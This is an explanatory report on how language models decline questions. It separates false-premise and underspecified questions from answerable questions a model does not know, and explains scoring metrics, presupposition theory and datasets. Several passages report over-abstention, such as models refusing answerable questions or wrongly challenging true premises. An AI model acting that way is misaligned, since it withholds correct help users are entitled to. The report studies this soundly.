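# Declining Unanswerable Questions and Declining Unknown Answers in Language Models

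## What it means for a language model to decline a question

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting one fragment of text, called a token, after another. It can produce something that reads like an answer to almost any question, including questions it should not answer. Research on abstention is about those questions. An abstention is a response that does not commit to an answer. It can be an admission of ignorance, a request for missing information or an explanation of what is wrong with the question.

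Suppose a user asks a model three questions. The first is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model answers correctly. The second asks for the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, a German film and theatre director. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), uses this as an example of a question on an obscure subject that a model knows little about, and this model knows too little to answer it. The third is the title of a paper by Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, and it has no correct answer because no linguist invented the lightbulb.

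"I don't know" is a good reply to the second question because a correct answer exists, this model lacks it, and the user learns to look elsewhere. It is a poor reply to the third because the user may keep looking for the linguist. A premise denial, a response asserting that something the question takes for granted is false or does not exist, would be better. Denying the premise of the second question would do more harm than answering "I don't know" to the third, because the model would falsely tell the user that Schlingensief never existed.

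Kim and colleagues asked five raters to compare replies to 100 questions that rested on a failed assumption. The raters preferred a reply that named the assumption the system could not verify to one that said only that the question was unanswerable. They also preferred it to a reply padded with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, so length does not explain the preference. The panel was small, with five raters on one company's internal platform, but the result is what one would expect.

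The lightbulb question is unanswerable, meaning that nobody could give a single correct answer to it as worded. Specifically, it is a false-premise question. Other unanswerable questions ask what nobody knows, or are underspecified, meaning they omit information needed to determine a single answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The fitting response is to ask for the weight, or to answer conditionally, with 5 milligrams times the weight in kilograms. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which trains models on reasoning problems with a missing premise, ranks both of these responses above a generic refusal.

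The Schlingensief question is an answerable unknown, meaning that it has a correct answer which the model being asked does not know or cannot work out. A question is answerable if it has a determinate correct answer, regardless of who is asked. Whether an answerable question is also an unknown depends on the model.

### Abstention and refusal

Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and they group the reasons for it under the query itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. Their formula for the decision uses three functions. The first, *a*(*x*), rates how far the query *x* can be answered. The second, *c*(*x*, *y*), rates the model's confidence in its response *y*, and the third, *h*, rates how well the query and response agree with human values. If any of the three is 0, the system abstains, and if all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, the designer chooses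 a rule for combining them. The notation separates unanswerable questions from unknown answers, since *a* takes only the query as input while *c* also takes the response. However, the formula is a scheme for designers, and it leaves open whether an actual model has anything corresponding to these two separate functions.

Refusals based on human values are a different subject. A model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may know how to do it, and the question has an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore separate refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright from abstention, and this report uses "abstention" in the same narrower sense. Developers also tend to test the two separately. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests and the wrongful refusal of harmless ones in one chapter, and factual hallucination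 in another.

A reply such as "I can't help with that" does not show whether the model lacks the information or is withholding it for safety. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of requests from shared templates, such as one asking how to find a target's phone number. The model has nothing to report if the target is fictional, and it should not help if the target is real and the information is sensitive.

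Some papers use "knowledge" labels for what this report calls false-premise questions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) adopt the survey's three groups and create their "model knowledge" questions by replacing a real name with an invented one. One question asks who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. No such novel exists outside the fictional material they drew on, so better knowledge would not help a model name its author. Son and colleagues also use fictional or nonexistent things to trigger what they call knowledge-based refusal. Results about "knowledge" refusals may therefore provide little evidence about questions that have an answer the model lacks.

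### Scoring a test

A response to a test question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. The table shows how many responses of each type one model gave to the three kinds of question from the opening example, using invented counts for 200 questions.

| Kind of question | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answer known | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Answerable unknown | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
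| False premise | not possible | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Any direct answer to a false-premise question counts as wrong, because it goes along with the premise. A premise denial counts as an abstention.

Abstention recall is how often the model abstains when it should. The last two rows hold 100 questions that call for abstention, and the model abstained on 50 of them, so recall is 50%. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were called for, which is 50 out of 60, or 83%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 62.5% here and is low if either precision or recall is low. Over-abstention is declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. The model did this on 10 of the 100 questions in the first row, a rate of 10%.

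These figures assume that the tester can tell the first row from the second, which is hard because the questions that belong in each row differ from model to model. A false premise is false for every model, so a tester can label it once. Many tests therefore mark only the unanswerable questions as calling for abstention. Scored that way, the same 200 responses give a recall of 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision drops from 83% to 50%, since the 20 admissions of ignorance in the second row now count as mistakes, and apparent over-abstention doubles to 20%. The recall formula that Wen and colleagues print gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, because it counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions but gives no credit for abstaining on such questions.

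Precision can mean quite different things in different papers, depending on which cases count as positive. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) treats correct answers as the positive cases, so its "precision" is the share of the model's answers that are right. For the invented model, that is 90 out of 140, or 64%.

These numbers don't measure whether the abstention suited the question. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count both saying "I don't know" and pointing out a problem in the question as abstentions. Under such a rule, a model could score perfectly on false-premise questions by answering "I don't know" to all of them, without detecting any false premises.

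### Why a test needs questions of both kinds

A model that declines everything has perfect recall. On the 200 questions above, its precision would be 50% and its F1 67%, higher than the 62.5% for the model that answered 90 questions correctly. Only the over-abstention rate, at 100%, reveals the problem. So a test of abstention has to include questions the model can answer and report the results on them.

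*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, shows what answerable questions add to a test of abstention. The model abstained on 30.9% of 110 false-premise questions but only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones, so it was responding to something in the false-premise questions. The first figure alone could not have shown this, because a model that declined about a third of all questions would produce the same result.

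Even with both sets, a score can change because the model's willingness to decline has changed, meaning its general readiness to abstain regardless of what it can tell about the question. Madhusudhan and colleagues varied this willingness directly using multiple-choice questions, and made half of them unanswerable by removing the correct option. On questions about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 32.8% of the unanswerable items under a plain prompt. A prompt that strongly urged it to abstain when unsure raised this to 62.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable items fell from 48.0% to 38.4%. The stronger prompt made the model more willing to abstain without adding to its knowledge of music, so it lost some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

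Recent models show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is about the same.

Matching the questions closely also addresses the concern that a model might be reacting to topic or style. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each of 194 science questions twice with the same wording, once with the correct option on the list and once with a wrong option in its place. The design is limited for present purposes because each question still has an answer even when the list omits it.

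### Confidence, probes, AUROC and correlation

Much of the evidence concerns what a model computes while producing its response. The simplest measure is answer confidence, the probability the model assigns to the answer it gives. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, averages the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the average corresponds to about 0.85 per token. Answer confidence is different from the confidence a model states when asked, and it doesn't directly measure whether the question was sound. For example, "Thomas Edison" might be a very probable continuation of the lightbulb question.

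As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from these activations, such as whether the question is answerable. The researcher trains the probe on questions with known labels and tests it on others. If the probe predicts the new labels well, the activations carry information related to the property, but the model may not use that information to choose its response. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only tends to occur with the property, such as a style of wording.

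Son and colleagues trained probes to separate requests refused for safety from harmless ones. The same probes also separated knowledge-based refusals from their answerable counterparts, with 80 to 86% accuracy across six models. Probes trained on knowledge-based refusals did worse on safety refusals, with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Abstention and safety refusal evidently share something inside the model but are not the same.

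Researchers often use the AUROC to measure how well a score or probe separates two groups. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if answer confidence has an AUROC of 0.8 for correctness, a random correct answer will have higher confidence than a random wrong one 80% of the time. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, researchers can compute it without choosing the threshold below which the model should abstain. This makes it useful for measuring a model's ability to distinguish the two groups separately from its willingness to decline. A model with a high AUROC may still abstain too often or too rarely if its threshold is poorly chosen.

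Another kind of evidence is a correlation across models, which compares two scores for each model, such as its recall on false-premise questions and its recall on answerable unknowns. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that score high on one tend to score high on the other. The choice of questions can reverse its sign. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models' accuracy with their abstention recall and found a positive correlation on mathematics problems with information removed, but a negative one on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. A positive correlation also has more than one possible cause. If some models decline more often than others on every kind of question, the two recalls will rise together even if the models cannot tell a false premise from a sound one.

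Two questions remain, and they need different evidence. The first is whether declining unanswerable questions and declining answerable questions when the model lacks the answer are one ability or two. One reason to expect two is that recognizing that no linguist invented the lightbulb takes knowledge of the subject, while declining the Schlingensief question takes some sign that knowledge is missing. But a single general signal that an answer is likely to be wrong could serve for both. The second question is whether models that are good at one are also good at the other, which could be true even if the two abilities work quite differently inside the model.

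## Questions that have no correct answer

Whether a question is answerable depends on the question, not on who is asked. A question is unanswerable if even a respondent who knew everything people have found out and recorded, but had only the question and whatever came with it, could not give a single correct answer.

The definition is limited to what came with the question because of cases like the dog's prescription. A vet who had weighed the dog that morning could tell its owner how much of the drug to give, even though the owner's message leaves out the weight. But the message alone does not determine a dose. If the owner had attached the dog's medical record, the same question would have been answerable. Answerability can therefore depend on a question's context and date, but not on who is answering.

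### Five kinds and the response that suits each

Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions in AbstentionBench into six overlapping scenarios. One covers recent events whose outcome may have changed since a model's training, and those questions have correct answers. The other five are the usual kinds of unanswerable question: false premise, missing context, unclear intent, no known answer and subjective. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) use the same five and propose that a model that directly answers such a question has in effect answered a different one. This is a useful way to see what goes wrong in each case, whether or not it describes what happens inside a model.

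*Reverse Question Answering* (2024) examined questions written by language models. One question, a good example of a false premise, asked how old Jonathan, the world's oldest tortoise, was when he died in 2022. Jonathan was still alive when the paper appeared, so no age can be correct. A model that replies with a number may be giving his age in 2022 instead. The best response corrects the premise and can then add that age in case the user wanted it.

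A question with missing context would be answerable if the user supplied more facts. Suppose someone writes that a train leaves at noon and travels at a steady speed, and asks when it arrives. A model that answers "three o'clock" has made up a speed and a distance. The user may well have both figures without realizing they were needed, so the best response asks for the speed and the distance specifically. A general request for "more details" would leave the user to guess which details matter.

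Some questions can't be answered as asked because they don't make clear what the user means. "What is the population of Georgia?" has one answer for the American state and another for the country. The obvious response is to ask which one the user means, but when there are only a few readings, a model can save the user a step by answering all of them. *ASQA* (2022), a collection of ambiguous questions with paragraph-long answers, takes this approach. It excludes 417 questions with more than six readings, because so many would not fit into a coherent paragraph. One question in its source collection had 46 readings, and in a case like that, asking is clearly better.

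Other questions are clear and complete, but nobody knows the answer, such as what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday. Kirichenko and colleagues describe such questions as lacking a documented, commonly agreed answer, and add that further details would not help. In practice, this distinguishes them from questions with missing context, where the user can supply what is missing. The best response is to say that nobody knows and preferably why, which here is that no record survives. "I don't know" is true but weaker, because the user may go on to ask someone else.

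The correct answer to a subjective question depends on a person's viewpoint or experience. Whether Rome is more beautiful than Paris depends partly on how much one likes ancient ruins, and the best response says so. Gourabathina and colleagues note that a model may instead report what people in general think, or invent some characteristic of the user and answer on that basis. Reporting general opinion is reasonable, though, if the model presents it as such. Which questions belong in this category is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers and would not accept "it depends on your values" as the best response to a moral dilemma.

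A question can fit two categories. In *Reverse Question Answering*, a model generated a question about "the unique property" that makes E8, a mathematical structure, interesting in theoretical physics. The paper classifies this question as having no agreed answer, because E8 has many interesting properties. It could equally be classified as having a false premise, because it assumes there is only one. Either way, a good response would mention several of the properties and point out that there is more than one.

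### What a question takes for granted

Philosophers and linguists call the things that a sentence takes for granted its presuppositions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who says that it's the knave that stole the tarts presupposes that somebody stole them. Someone who asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" is unsure whether the knave did it but still presupposes that somebody did.

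The modern debate began with statements about things that do not exist. France was a republic when Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, considered the sentence "The present King of France is bald". He analyzed it as making three claims at once: that there is a king of France, that there is only one, and that he is bald. With *K* for "is now king of France" and *B* for "is bald", the sentence becomes:

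∃*x* (*Kx* ∧ ∀*y* (*Ky* → *y* = *x*) ∧ *Bx*)

In words, there is some *x* who is king of France, anyone who is king of France is that same *x*, and *x* is bald. The first claim is false, so the whole sentence is false. It seems that either this sentence or its opposite, "The present King of France is not bald", ought to be true, yet the king is neither among the bald things nor among the things that are not bald. Russell replied that the opposite sentence has two readings. It is false if it means that there is a king of France who is not bald, and true if it means only that there is no bald king of France.

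Peter Strawson, a philosopher at Oxford, rejected Russell's analysis in a 1950 paper. Cohen (2008) explains the objection in *Strawson*, a set of lecture notes on the paper. A speaker who uses a sentence of this kind picks out a person and says something about him. If there is no such person, the speaker has said nothing about anybody, and so nothing true or false. Strawson therefore treats the king's existence as a condition for making a claim at all, rather than as part of the claim, as Russell did.

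Both were writing about statements. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* extends the idea to questions, which inherit the presuppositions of their possible direct answers. *Questions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a similar definition that the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel gave in 1976. A direct answer, true or false, gives exactly what the question asks for. A question presupposes a statement if none of its direct answers can be true unless that statement is true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, that there was a quorum and that there was not, and both require that the meeting happened. Belnap and Steel call the reply that the meeting never took place a corrective answer, and do not count it as a direct one.

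The three views have different consequences for answering "Is the present King of France bald?" For Russell, "yes" is false, while a bare "no" is true on one reading and false on the other. Since a listener could easily take "no" to mean that the king has hair, a careful speaker would add that there is no king. For Strawson, "yes" and "no" are both out of place, and the right reply is "There is no king of France," which rejects the question. Belnap and Steel reach the same reply if "he is not bald" means that there is a king with hair, because then no direct answer is true. They don't have to decide whether the direct answers are false or neither true nor false.

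All three views therefore favor denying the premise and disagree only about a bare "no". This difference matters when scoring a test. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. Bloom answered that they are not, which is true on the reading that Russell would defend, but then added that tigers' eggs are smaller. The addition shows that the model went along with the premise that tigers lay eggs, which a grader could not have known from the "no" alone.

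Strawson's view is the hardest to turn into a scoring rule, because people do not consistently speak as it predicts. Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses an example that Strawson himself gave in 1954. A seller tells a buyer that the lodger next door has offered twice the price, but there is no lodger. The buyer can properly reply "That's false", and the seller could hardly object that the question of truth does not arise.

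The dispute between Russell and Strawson makes little difference to the lightbulb question, because "Noam Chomsky invented the lightbulb" is about a real linguist and is false, as is the same sentence with any other linguist's name. The question fits Belnap and Steel's definition because every direct answer names a linguist and none of these answers is true. The failed presupposition is that some linguist invented the lightbulb.

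### Collecting and writing false premises

Researchers can build a test of false-premise questions by collecting ones that people have really asked or by writing their own. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) uses questions from ELI5, short for "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked why people don't get badly burned in saunas if water has to reach 100 degrees to become steam. Another asked how power plants store electric current, which they don't do.

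Yu and colleagues could not expect annotators to know all the science involved, so they relied on the forum's users, who vote for the replies they find best. Annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment. They discarded the question if it was subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience, and otherwise judged whether the comment identified a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote out the presupposition and a correction, each as a short statement. Two people labeled every question independently, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 8,466 labeled questions, 2,202 (26%) had a false presupposition.

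Few of these questions resemble the one about the king of France. In a sample of 50, only 6% assumed that something exists when it does not. More often the user had a mistaken idea about how something works or why it happens. Yu and colleagues also define presupposition more broadly than Belnap and Steel do, to include whatever a speaker would expect others to accept as background. One user asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, and the top comment explained that the blocks are not very strong. By Belnap and Steel's test this question is sound, because it has a true answer, which is that the blocks are weak. Yu and colleagues count it as a false-premise question because nobody would ask it without assuming that the blocks were strong.

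The broader notion captures more of the confusion in real questions, but people find it harder to apply. When two people tried to detect the false presuppositions by searching the web, without seeing the top comment, they scored an average F1 of 70.9 over the two classes. With the comment they scored 85.1. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors that people made without the comment. About a third came from ambiguity, either in the language or in whether the user had made the assumption, and nearly a quarter came from conflicting information on the web. The CREPE labels are therefore best understood as the judgment of a well-informed community, and some of them are debatable.

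In 2023, Najoung Kim, who also worked on the lightbulb paper, and three others built a smaller set called (QA)², short for question answering with questionable assumptions. Its questions come from real search-engine queries. According to *PreWoMe* (2023), which used the set to test a method for answering questions, it has 32 questions for adapting a system and 570 for evaluating it. Half the questions in each group have a false presupposition. This even split makes the two halves easy to compare, but it means that (QA)² can't be used to estimate how common false premises are.

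Hu and colleagues built FalseQA entirely from questions written for the dataset. They first wrote 29 examples and sorted them into eight types of error. Twenty annotators then wrote questions of each type, using a list of words for inspiration. The largest type, at 23%, gives something a property it lacks, as in "How long has the Sun been transparent?" Others involve an event that never happened ("When did Zuckerberg start Google?") or a position beyond the end of a list ("What is the 50th largest province in China?"). Each annotator also explained what was wrong with the question and corrected it with as few changes as possible. "List a software that is developed by Edison" became a question about Bill Gates. The dataset has 2,365 of these pairs, with 1,187 for training, 491 for validation and 687 for testing.

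Such close matching gives FalseQA an advantage over questions from a forum, but hardly anyone would ask its questions in earnest. Yu and colleagues avoided invented questions for that reason. Hu and colleagues wanted premises that any person would see through, and thought that the mistakes people really make would be too hard to spot. The two sets therefore test different things. A model may fail on CREPE because it has learned the same misconception about physics as the user, but that is a less plausible explanation for failures on FalseQA. In the tiger example, all five of the existing models that Hu and colleagues tried answered as if the premise were true, but four of them correctly answered that tigers do not lay eggs when asked directly. These models dated from 2022 or earlier, and Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT already handled such questions well.

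Estimates of how often people ask false-premise questions depend on where researchers look and what they count. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labeled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%. They compare their figure with 21% from Kim and colleagues, but that figure covers only the unanswerable questions in a set of Google queries, and it includes premises that a system could not verify. Yu and colleagues report false presuppositions in under 5% of all the questions in that set. The share is probably that low because the set's makers had filtered it heavily.

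The share of questions with false premises matters because a correction helps only if it is right. Wang and colleagues gave models a list of premises and asked which were true. Working without any documents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 92% of the false premises and 26% of the true ones about people, places and other things with entries in the database Wikidata. If 100 chat questions each had one premise, 13 of them false, the model would make 12 proper corrections and about 23 mistaken ones at those rates. On questions about cancer, it rejected two thirds of the true premises. Wagner likewise found that models told to check premises challenged 57% of the sound questions. Correcting the premise is still the best response to a false-premise question, but a model that cannot reliably recognize false premises may do more harm by trying to correct them.

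### Hard cases for the definition

A sensible rule is that a question is underspecified only if the context leaves two or more plausible readings and these have different answers. "Where is Paris?" has at least two readings, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it would be tiresome to ask which one the user means. If a second possible reading were enough to make a question unanswerable, many ordinary questions would be. *ASQA* reports that at least one annotator found ambiguity in 7,207 of the 14,042 questions in AmbigQA, the collection it drew on. Yablo's example of a square root shows why the rule also requires the answers to differ. The number 9 has two square roots, 3 and −3, but both are odd, so the answer to "Is the square root of 9 odd?" is yes.

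This rule leaves "plausible" somewhat vague. When one reading is far more likely than the rest, a model can answer that reading and make clear which one it chose, for example by saying that Paris is in northern France. How likely the reading must be should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. It makes sense for a model to ask for clarification about a drug dose even when it would guess on an equally ambiguous trivia question.

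A question can also have a correct answer despite a false premise. Yablo takes another example from Strawson, in which someone says that the United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties. No American body has that name, but the speaker evidently means the House of Representatives, and most people would be more inclined to call the statement true than false. If a user asked whether the Chamber of Deputies had members from two major parties, the best response would be "yes", along with the correct name. This question should therefore not be grouped with the false-premise questions that are unanswerable.

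Whether a false premise matters can depend on what the user wants. Yablo quotes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about people comparing two politicians, Daniels and O'Leary, whom they wrongly believe to be the candidates for president. The discussion is a waste of time if they are deciding how to vote, but the mistake hardly matters if they are interested in the two men's characters. CREPE includes some questions with similarly mild errors. One user asked how insects survive the winter when they have such short lives, and the top comment objected that some insects live longer. Yu and colleagues report that another group found false presuppositions in only 10% of questions from the same forum. That figure is lower than CREPE's 26% mainly because the other group did not count comments that only partly rejected a premise. Some of the questions in CREPE's 26% therefore have usable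 answers.

Even the best-known example in FalseQA is open to challenge. Hu and colleagues treat "How many eyes does the sun have?" as resting on the false premise that the sun has eyes, but "none" is a natural and true reply. If zero counts as a direct answer to a "how many" question, then by Belnap and Steel's definition this question does not presuppose that the sun has eyes, and it is answerable. "What color are the sun's eyes?" would avoid the problem, since every color is wrong. The difference matters little to a user, because "none" also corrects the mistake, but it matters more in a test, where a grader has to decide whether "none" is an answer or an abstention.

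A question that nobody can answer may still have a correct answer. In 1990, mathematicians did not know whether any positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat had claimed in the seventeenth century that none do, but nobody had found a proof, so the best response in 1990 was that nobody knew. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995 that the answer is no. That answer was already true in 1990, so by Belnap and Steel's definition the question was never defective, unlike a question with a false premise. It was unanswerable only because nobody knew the answer at the time, and the question about Shakespeare's birthday meal is unanswerable for the same reason.

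A claim that nobody knows the answer to a question should include a date, because open problems can be solved. Once someone solves one, a test that labels it unanswerable will start to penalize correct answers. A model that finds a proof itself should give the proof rather than abstain. A model trained before the solution appeared will be wrong if it says that nobody knows, and would do better to say that the problem was unsolved as of its training. The question is now answerable, but that model doesn't know the answer.

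## Questions that have an answer the model does not know

Whether a question is an answerable unknown depends on the model as well as the question. The question of whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true is an answerable unknown for a model trained only on text written before the proof, but not for a model trained on text about the proof.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, puts this into a formula. It represents a piece of knowledge *k* by the set *Q*ₖ of all the question-and-answer pairs that express it, such as different ways of asking for Schlingensief's occupation. For a model with parameters θ, the knowledge is "model-specific unknown" if

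*P*θ(*a* | *q*) < ε for every pair (*q*, *a*) in *Q*ₖ

The formula means that the model gives the right answer a probability below some cutoff ε under every wording. It depends on the model's parameters, θ, so the label can differ between models. The survey has a separate class, "model-agnostic unknown", for what no human knows. For this class, *Q*ₖ is empty, so the model's parameters make no difference.

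The terms vary between papers, which can mislead readers. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses almost the same formula but calls whatever a particular model cannot answer under any wording "unanswerable knowledge", even though another model might answer all of it.

The formula covers every wording, but a tester can only try a few. A model that fails when asked for Schlingensief's occupation might still complete the phrase "the German theatre director Christoph" with his surname. Whether a model can produce an answer also depends on how it is run. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested whether models had stored a set of facts and whether they could recall them. Strong models of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly. When the models could reason before answering,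 the failures fell to 11 or 12%. So a question can be an answerable unknown for a model when it answers directly but not when it reasons first.

Some researchers would reserve "unknown" for facts that the model never stored. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates wrong answers caused by missing knowledge from those a model gives despite having the knowledge. The difference matters to a developer, because only new information will fix the first kind, while extra reasoning may fix the second. It matters less to a user, who gets a wrong answer either way. When deciding whether a model should abstain, it makes sense to count a question as unknown if the model, run as it is, cannot produce the answer.

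### Inferring the label from behavior

Unknowns differ from model to model, so a tester cannot label them in advance and has to see what each model does.

Models can answer some very obscure questions correctly, so choosing such questions does not ensure that the answers are unknown to them. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a test of 3,000 questions, a quarter of them about obscure but true facts. The 14 models in their main analysis answered 23.6% of these correctly and without hedging. Questions about events after a model's training are safer, but the models still answered 4.8% of them correctly, perhaps because some of the events were easy to guess.

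The simplest way to find the questions a model can't answer is to ask each one once and label it unknown if the answer is wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purging the Gray Zone* that a lucky guess makes an unknown question look known, and that an answer in an unexpected format can make a known question look unknown. If the model answers a question correctly only some of the time, the label also depends on chance.

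One way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the question several times. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* to build an "Idk" ("I don't know") dataset. They had Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model Meta released in 2023, answer each question from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times with some randomness. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. They then set a threshold for the share of correct responses, usually 1.0, which meant the model counted as knowing an answer only if all ten responses were correct. By that standard, it knew the answers to 45% of the 11,313 test questions and 25% of a set of real Google queries.

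Other models got different labels for the same questions. Larger versions of Llama 2 had fewer questions labeled unknown. Cheng and colleagues therefore made a separate dataset for each model they trained.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how likely a question is to count as known. The table gives this chance under three rules, for invented cases in which the model's responses are independent.

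| Chance that a response is correct | One response, correct | At least 5 of 10 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (knows the answer but sometimes slips) | 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 50% (guesses on a yes-or-no question) | 50% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 25% (guesses among four names) | 25% | 8% | under 0.1% |

Requiring ten correct responses almost eliminates lucky guesses, but it also labels most questions in the first row unknown. If a model abstained on one of those, Cheng and colleagues would count the abstention as correct, even though the model would probably have answered correctly. A threshold of one half labels the first row correctly but counts most of the yes-or-no guesses as knowledge. No threshold works for both the first row and the yes-or-no guesses, because the number of correct responses does not show why they were correct.

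An alternative is to keep only the questions on which a model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. An and colleagues describe a stricter version of an earlier training method that does this with ten answers per question. This makes the labels more reliable, but a test built this way would leave out the questions on which it is hardest to decide whether to abstain.

Repeated sampling can also misclassify a question at any threshold. A model that has never come across a certain painter might answer "Italian" ten times out of ten when asked for her nationality, because her name sounds Italian. If she was Italian, the question counts as known, although the model knows nothing about her. A question can also count as unknown when the model does know the answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a case in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce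 it in 1,000 attempts.

A tester can also replace the two labels with the error probability, the chance that the model's answer to a question would be wrong. The error probabilities in the table are 10%, 50% and 75%. An unstable answer then gets an intermediate value instead of being forced into one group. The lucky guess about the painter still gets an error probability of zero, and the tester needs many responses to estimate the value for any single question. With ten responses, a question whose true error probability is 50% could easily appear to be at 20% or 80%. These errors tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, so error probability is better suited to measuring a model's overall ability than to labeling individual questions.

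### The Refusal Index

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, use error probability in this way. By "refusal" they mean abstention on factual questions, and safety does not come into it. A model that is good at abstaining should decline more often on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. For each question *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the probability that the model declines and *w*ᵢ the probability that its answer would be wrong if it had to give one. The Refusal Index is the correlation between the two rankings:

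Refusal Index = corr(rank(*r*ᵢ), rank(*w*ᵢ))

The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the questions the model is most inclined to decline are exactly the ones it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 if its declining is unrelated to its errors. Only the order of the questions counts, so a model that became more cautious on every question without changing that order would keep the same score.

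Measuring *r*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ directly would take many responses to every question. Pan and colleagues instead estimate the correlation from two runs. In the first run, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it gets only the questions it declined, with a prompt that tells it always to answer. The tester then knows whether the model declined each question and whether its answer was wrong. Here are invented results for 600 questions.

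| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined in the first run | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Answered in the first run | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The method next assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to decline it and one for how likely the model is to get it wrong. The two scores are assumed to jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The model declines when the first score passes one cutoff and errs when the second passes another. The total number of questions declined and the total number wrong determine the cutoffs. Here each total is half the questions, so both cutoffs are at the average.

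The tester then finds the *ρ* that makes the four counts most probable. When both cutoffs are at the average, the expected share of questions that are both declined and wrong is 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/2π. The observed share is 200 out of 600, or 1/3, which gives *ρ* = 0.5. A standard formula converts this to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2) ≈ 0.48

With the totals unchanged, the index would have been 0 if only 150 of the 300 declined questions were ones the model would get wrong, and 1 if all 300 were. The model would have declined half the questions in all three cases, so the rate of declining cannot measure how well it identifies the questions it would get wrong.

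Real models that decline equally often can also differ in how well they choose which questions to decline. Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that is difficult even for strong models. GLM-4.5-Air and the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B each declined 71% of the questions, and their accuracy was similar, at 5% and 4%. But Qwen3-32B was better at choosing which questions to decline. Its Refusal Index was 0.34, compared with 0.15 for GLM-4.5-Air, and the margins of error do not overlap.

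Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score, 0.52, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 0.12. More accurate models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the questions correctly, far more than either Claude model, but scored 0.28. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index across models. A model's developer was a better predictor of its score, which suggests that training methods matter more than size.

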